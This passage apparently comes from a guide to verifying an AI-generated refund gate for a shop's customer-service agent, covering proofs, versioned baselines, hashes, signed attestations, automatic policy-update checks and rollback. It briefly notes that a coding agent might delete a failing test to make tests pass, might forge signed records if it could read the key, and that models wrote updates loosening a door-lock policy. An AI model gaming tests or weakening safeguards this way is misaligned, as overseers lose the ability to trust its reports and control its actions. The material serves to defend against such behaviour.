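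The mistake is that the proof limits a number in the database, while R3 limits the money the shop sends. If the specification refers to money sent, the proof fails at the negative refund, which shows that the gate needs to require a positive amount. The proof also assumes that the gate checks and records each request before considering the next. Two requests that arrive together can break that assumption.

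| Part of the chain | Worth proving? |
|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R4 | No. Tests at and around each limit are enough. |
| R3 over a series of refunds | Yes, with money sent as the quantity to limit and requests handled one at a time. |
| Translation of the rules into running code | Only if the shop compiles many rules from a restricted language. Then each compilation should have its own proof. |
| A solver's answer that two versions of a rule are equivalent | Yes, by asking the solver for a certificate. |
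| The order database and payment software | No. Restrict access to them, test them with the gate and list them as trusted. |

A shop that issues fifty refunds a week could reasonably skip the proof of R3 and compare its refunds with the payment provider's records every night. It might lose a little money before it found a fault, but a company that sends million-dollar payments can't accept that delay.

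A proof of the gate would not catch mistakes in the rules themselves, such as the loophole in R4 for split refunds, a wrong choice between calendar days and 24-hour periods in R2, or the overly broad airline rule in NOMOS. It also would not stop the agent from promising a refund in the chat. If the carrier marks a parcel as delivered when it is still in the van, the gate will correctly apply R1 to a false record.

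Even the program that checks a proof can be wrong, as the bug in Lean's kernel showed, but a misunderstanding between the policy's owner and the person who writes the specification is a bigger risk for a shop. Before paying for a proof of R3, the shop should ask the owner to go through the specification with a few real orders, including one with a partial refund, and say how much each customer should get.

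## Version control and re-verification after changes

A review, a test result or a proof applies to the version of the checker that was examined. If a programmer later edits even one line, the team has to work out which evidence still holds, and it can do so only if it recorded exactly what was examined.

### What a baseline contains

Engineers call this record a baseline. It lists the exact versions the evidence applies to, and nobody can change it without permission. It must list more than the code. NASA's software engineering handbook applies configuration management, which means controlling versions, to all of a project's products, tools, data and components. The refund gate's baseline has eight parts.

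| Item | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Policy text | The wording of R1 to R4 and the date it took effect |
| Specification | The owner's answers, such as whether "the sum paid" includes delivery |
| Checker code | The file that runs in production |
| Dependencies | The versions of Python and every library, and the layout of the order database |
| Test set | Every request with its required verdict, including the cases kept from the generator |
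| Generator | The model's full version name, the prompt, the settings and the model's reply |
| Deployment settings | The server's time zone, time limits, and what the payment software does without a verdict |
| Review record | Who examined which version, what they found, and why they excluded any case or mutant |

The shop should identify each file by a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing `> 30` to `>= 30` in the gate produces a completely different hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so if the file in production has the same hash as the file in the review record, it is the file the reviewer read.

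The reasons in the review record matter as much as the results. For example, if the carrier changes how it fills in delivery dates, the shop can see from the reviewer's note on the excluded R1 mutant which test to add.

### Why the prompt is not enough

The same prompt can produce a different program each time it is run. A team that keeps only the prompt and regenerates the checker for each release, as programmers often keep only source code and recompile it when they need to, might therefore get a different checker.

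Setting the temperature to zero turns off the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites this effect as a fundamental source of variation in model outputs. When two next words have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program may then differ.

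*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 runs by coding agents, in which results from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points and varied even at temperature zero. The company that hosts a model can also update it. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025), which tested models on repairing software builds, notes that the same input may produce equivalent repairs or one that omits critical lines.

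The shop should therefore keep the reviewed code and deploy that file. The prompt is still worth keeping, because if the gate turns out to misread "within 30 days", the shop can look for the same mistake in other checkers generated with the same model and prompt.

### How aviation controls changes

DO-178C, the airborne software standard, requires developers to set and archive baselines at defined stages. After that, someone must evaluate, authorise and record every change. Umer lists four kinds of record:

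- a configuration index, which lists everything needed to build the software
- an environment index, which lists the hardware and tools needed to rebuild and retest it
- change records, which give the reason for each approved change and its likely effects
- problem reports, which describe misbehaviour, departures from the plans and gaps in the documents, and how the team resolved them

A problem report for the gate might describe the second $50 refund on an $80 order. It would include the request, the hash of the gate that accepted it, the cause, the repair and the test that now covers it.

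NASA has required its projects to name who may authorise changes to each item and who may make them. In the shop, only the policy's owner should authorise changes to R1–R4, and only the reviewer should change the tests. The programmer can edit the code but can't release it alone.

#### When a tool needs requalification

DO-330, the companion standard on tools, covers a similar question for tools that a project has already qualified. Pothon describes three cases in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013).

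| What changed | What the user must show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and the new project needs the same qualification level or a lower one |
| Only the environment, such as a new workstation | The environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one in use, and the user's own checks of the tool still apply |
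| The tool | An impact analysis identifies which checks to repeat |

Users can handle a change of environment without the tool's developer, which makes it much cheaper than a change to the tool.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, interprets these cases as one test of whether the change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the objectives it supports. On this reading, a qualification lapses unless whoever wants to keep it shows that nothing relevant has changed. Similarly, under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *AC 20 115D*, developers who want to keep using previously accepted processes should support a claim of no significant change with an analysis of what did change.

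### Five changes to the refund gate

The shop has not qualified its generator, so the DO-330 cases do not strictly apply. The test about relationships is still useful for the gate, because each piece of evidence depends on only some parts of the baseline.

| What changed | What still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The meaning of the clauses that did not change | The specification and cases for the changed clause, the code, and every test |
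| Checker code | The specification and the required verdicts | Every test, the mutants, and a reading of the changed lines |
| Generator | All evidence about the deployed gate | Nothing until someone generates a new gate, which then needs a full review |
| Library | The specification, the required verdicts and the reading of the gate's own code | Every test, plus a check of any data the library supplies |
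| The AI system being checked | Tests and proofs of the gate's verdict on a given request | Both error rates on fresh outputs, the share of violations, and the tests of retries |

Changing the model that generates checkers does not affect a checker that is already running, because that checker's file stays the same. The change matters when the team next requests a checker. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) notes that small changes in a model's version can change results substantially. Good results from the old model are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the new model's code.

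Replacing the agent is easier to overlook, because the hashes of the gate's files don't change. The gate still gives the same verdict on the same proposal, but a new agent makes different proposals. The false accept rate measured with the old agent may therefore be far too low for the new one, so the shop should collect the new agent's proposals in a test run before any money moves.

Human labels on old requests remain valid after most of these changes, because the right verdict depends on the policy and the order record. A programmer can therefore run a new version of the code on the same labelled requests. But if she used those requests to find the fault she has just fixed, she can't also use them to estimate the new version's error rate.

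### Finding everything the gate depends on

An updated library can change the gate's behaviour without changing the gate's file. For example, a new version of a date library might start treating timestamps that have no time zone as local time, which would change some delivery dates.

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) ties each claim, such as "the tests pass", to a combined hash of the part of the program it names and everything that part imports. If the gate imports a date module, which imports a time-zone module, an edit to the time-zone module changes all three combined hashes, and the claim about the gate becomes stale. In five public projects, hashing only the named part missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed a new check. Hashing the whole project missed none but made every claim stale after every edit. With the combined hash, 7.9% to 81.9% of claims needed a new check, depending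 on the project.

The method works only for dependencies that the tool can find. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often people leave one out in 714 public machine-learning projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step only when one of its listed dependencies has changed. They replayed 38,083 changes and found that following these lists avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, this meant reusing a result even though imported code or a referenced settings file had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36.

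Automatically adding each step's imports to its dependency list reduced the rate from 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the study had found the missing dependencies largely by following the same imports. The study could not detect files that a program opens using a name computed at run time, so the true rates may be higher.

The refund gate's tests take seconds, so the shop should rerun all of them after any change. It needs to consider reusing earlier results only for slow human work, such as a review of the code that supplies delivery dates. Even then, it can repeat a random share of the reviews it would otherwise reuse. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla give the chance of missing a bad dependency as (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the share repeated and n is the number of releases the dependency affects. Repeating 10% over 20 releases leaves a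 12% chance of missing it.

### Protecting the evidence

The shop should store the baseline specification and tests where neither the generator nor the programmer can edit them, because a coding agent told to make all tests pass might do so by deleting a failing test. The shop should also test that protection, because Philipp's farm at first let through some edits to frozen specifications.

Tiwari and colleagues add a simple release check that records how many tests ran and blocks the release if the number drops, unless a person approves it. The check would catch a deleted test, but not one replaced with a test that always passes. A hash of the test set would reveal both changes.

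A separate party should then download the baseline files to an empty machine, compare their hashes and rerun every test. The programmer's computer may hold an old stored result or a library that he patched and forgot about, and either could make a faulty gate pass.

#### Signing the result

The person who ran the tests can record the result in an attestation, a digitally signed statement. She signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that she signed it and that nobody has altered it since. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the widely used in-toto format, which has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. For the gate, the subject would be the hash of the code file, and the type would be "test result". The predicate would contain the hashes of the specification and test set, the environment, the date and the number of tests that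 passed.

The payment software hashes the deployed file and compares the result with the subject before sending any requests to the gate. This catches a file that someone swapped after the tests. *Kettle* (2026), a system for signing software builds, uses the same comparison to reject swapped files.

Evidence with a valid signature may still not apply to the release being checked. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check and tried to get past it in nine ways, such as presenting results from an earlier version or letting a team sign for its own work.

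| What the release check examines | Manipulations blocked, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Whether every scheduled test passed | 1 |
| Whether each required result has a valid signature and the release names the current policy | 3 |
| Also whether the right person signed, and whether the versions, policy, setting and date match | 8 |

The ninth was an undeclared dependency, which no version of the check could detect. The scenarios were the researchers' own, so the counts show which examinations matter but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

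*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the tests, code review and security scan for a software release each produce a separate attestation, with an expiry date and the release's identifier. The system rejects the release if any attestation is missing, expired or copied from another release.

An attestation shows who did what to which file, but *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against automatically treating it as proof that the software meets its requirements. Its wording should therefore match the evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) contrasts a proof checker, which may establish a theorem under stated assumptions, with a program that tries random inputs, which can show only that no failure was found within a stated limit. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that a producer who can read the signing key can forge the record, so the agent must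 not have access to the key.

### Changing the refund window from 30 to 14 days

Suppose the owner shortens the refund window in R2 to 14 days, day 14 included, and the programmer changes `> 30` to `> 14`. The shop can verify this edit thoroughly because it can work out in advance which verdicts should change.

The reviewer creates one request for each whole day from 0 to 60, all of which satisfy R1, R3 and R4. She runs the 61 requests through both versions of the gate.

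| Days since delivery | Requests | Old gate | New gate | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 15 | Accept | Accept | 0 |
| 15–30 | 16 | Accept | Refuse | 16 |
| 31–60 | 30 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

Exactly 16 verdicts must change, all from acceptance to refusal, and any other change is a defect. If the programmer wrote `>= 14`, there would be 17 changes, because the gate would also refuse day 14, and with `> 15` there would be 15, because it would still accept day 15. The reviewer should compare the days as well as the total, since two mistakes could cancel out in the count.

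These requests test only R2. If the programmer had asked the generator to rewrite the whole function, the new version might again compare only the current refund with the sum paid, and all 61 verdicts would still be right. The reviewer therefore also reruns the full test set. A required verdict may change only for a request from day 15 to day 30 that the old policy allowed. For example, the gate must now refuse the refund of exactly $500 on day 30 from the earlier test. The reviewer changes that required verdict herself and adds a test with the same request on day 14, which the gate must accept.

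She can also replay last month's requests through both versions, using the order records as they stood at the time. Each difference should be a refund that the old gate accepted between day 15 and day 30. Neither comparison can expose a fault that both versions share, such as accepting a refund of −$50.

The owner also has to decide whether the new limit applies to orders already placed, since a customer who bought a coat last week was promised 30 days. If the limit should cover only orders placed on or after December 1, the specification needs another clause and the gate needs the order date. The reviewer then runs the 61 requests twice, first with order dates before December 1 and then with dates on or after it. No verdicts should change in the first run, and the same 16 should change in the second.

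The help page and the agent's instructions must change at the same time as the gate. Otherwise the agent will keep promising day-20 refunds that the gate blocks. The shop also needs new violating requests from days 15 to 30, because its old set for R2 contains only requests from day 31 onwards.

### Letting a program approve an update

Some systems rewrite their agents' instructions automatically, so waiting for a person to approve every change may be impractical. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, built a check that approves an updated policy only if it can establish that the new policy never allows anything the old one blocked. Any other change goes to the owner.

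The main example is a policy for unlocking a front door. It has six conditions that must hold and one prohibition, which applies when the home is in vacation or lockdown mode. One condition is that a phone, camera or door button has signaled the resident's presence within the last 30 seconds. For each old condition, the check looks for a new condition on the same piece of data that is at least as strict, so the 30-second limit could be shortened to 15 seconds but not extended to 120. The new policy must also keep every prohibition at least as broad. This comparison is possible because the policy language has only seven operators, such as "equals" and "is one of", whereas no program could reliably make such a comparison for arbitrary Python code.

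Zhan and colleagues tested the check on altered versions of the door policy. It rejected all 140 loosened versions, 125 with one or more conditions removed and 15 with a condition weakened, and passed all 16 tightened versions. The researchers also asked six language model configurations to update the policy. The models wrote every requested update, including 12 that loosened the policy for convenience. The check blocked those 12 and passed the 12 that tightened it. All these versions came from one policy, so the results are stronger evidence about this policy language than about policies with more complicated rules.

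In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues tested the evaluator, the program that applies a policy to each request. They wrote a second decision function for the door policy and compared the two programs on 200,000 random states of the home, replacing each field with junk 20% of the time. The programs agreed every time. This comparison did not test the update check, and both programs could contain the same misinterpretation of the policy. The researchers also planted faults in eight copies of the evaluator, and each copy failed at least one of their tests.

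If the policy were written in this language, the check would approve the shop's change from 30 to 14 days because the new window is narrower. It would also approve a typo that made the window 4 days. Refusing too often is usually the safer mistake for a door lock, but a shop that does so denies customers money they are owed. The shop should therefore require its owner's approval for any change that widens or narrows the window.

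The check also cannot fix a bad starting policy. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions about the resident's presence from the policy, the evaluator allowed all 24 test requests with outdated or unacceptable evidence that anyone was home. Automatic updates could tighten such a policy many times without restoring the missing conditions.

### Rolling back and running without a checker

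The shop should decide before a release what will make it return to the previous version of the gate. Good reasons include a hash that doesn't match the attestation, a changed verdict that the new policy doesn't explain, and a confirmed false accept of an output that the old gate would have refused. Rolling back doesn't help if the old gate has the same fault.

A rollback should restore the whole baseline, including the libraries and settings, because nobody has tested the old code with a new database layout. Someone should also read the problem reports filed since the old version was current, because that version may contain a fault that the team has since fixed.

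After a policy change, the old gate may be wrong even though it passed every test at the time. If the shop goes back to the 30-day gate while the 14-day rule is in force, every refund the gate approves from day 15 to day 30 is a false accept. Until the new gate is ready, the shop has no verified gate for its current policy unless the owner reinstates the 30-day rule.

In that case the payment software should refuse to send any money on the agent's request alone. Zhan and colleagues' evaluator likewise denies any action for which no policy is loaded. The refund requests go to employees, and the agent tells customers that a person will decide, without promising the result. At two minutes each, 10,000 requests a week would take about 333 hours, the work of more than eight full-time employees. A shop of that size should decide in advance who will do this work and which refunds they will handle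 first.

Stopping is not always safe. A drone in flight can't wait for an employee, so it should switch to the simpler backup controller that runtime assurance provides.

Once a verified gate is back, it must process the waiting requests using the date each customer asked, because someone who asked on day 13 should not lose a refund because the answer came on day 16. It must also count any refunds that employees paid in the meantime, or a customer could receive the same $50 twice.
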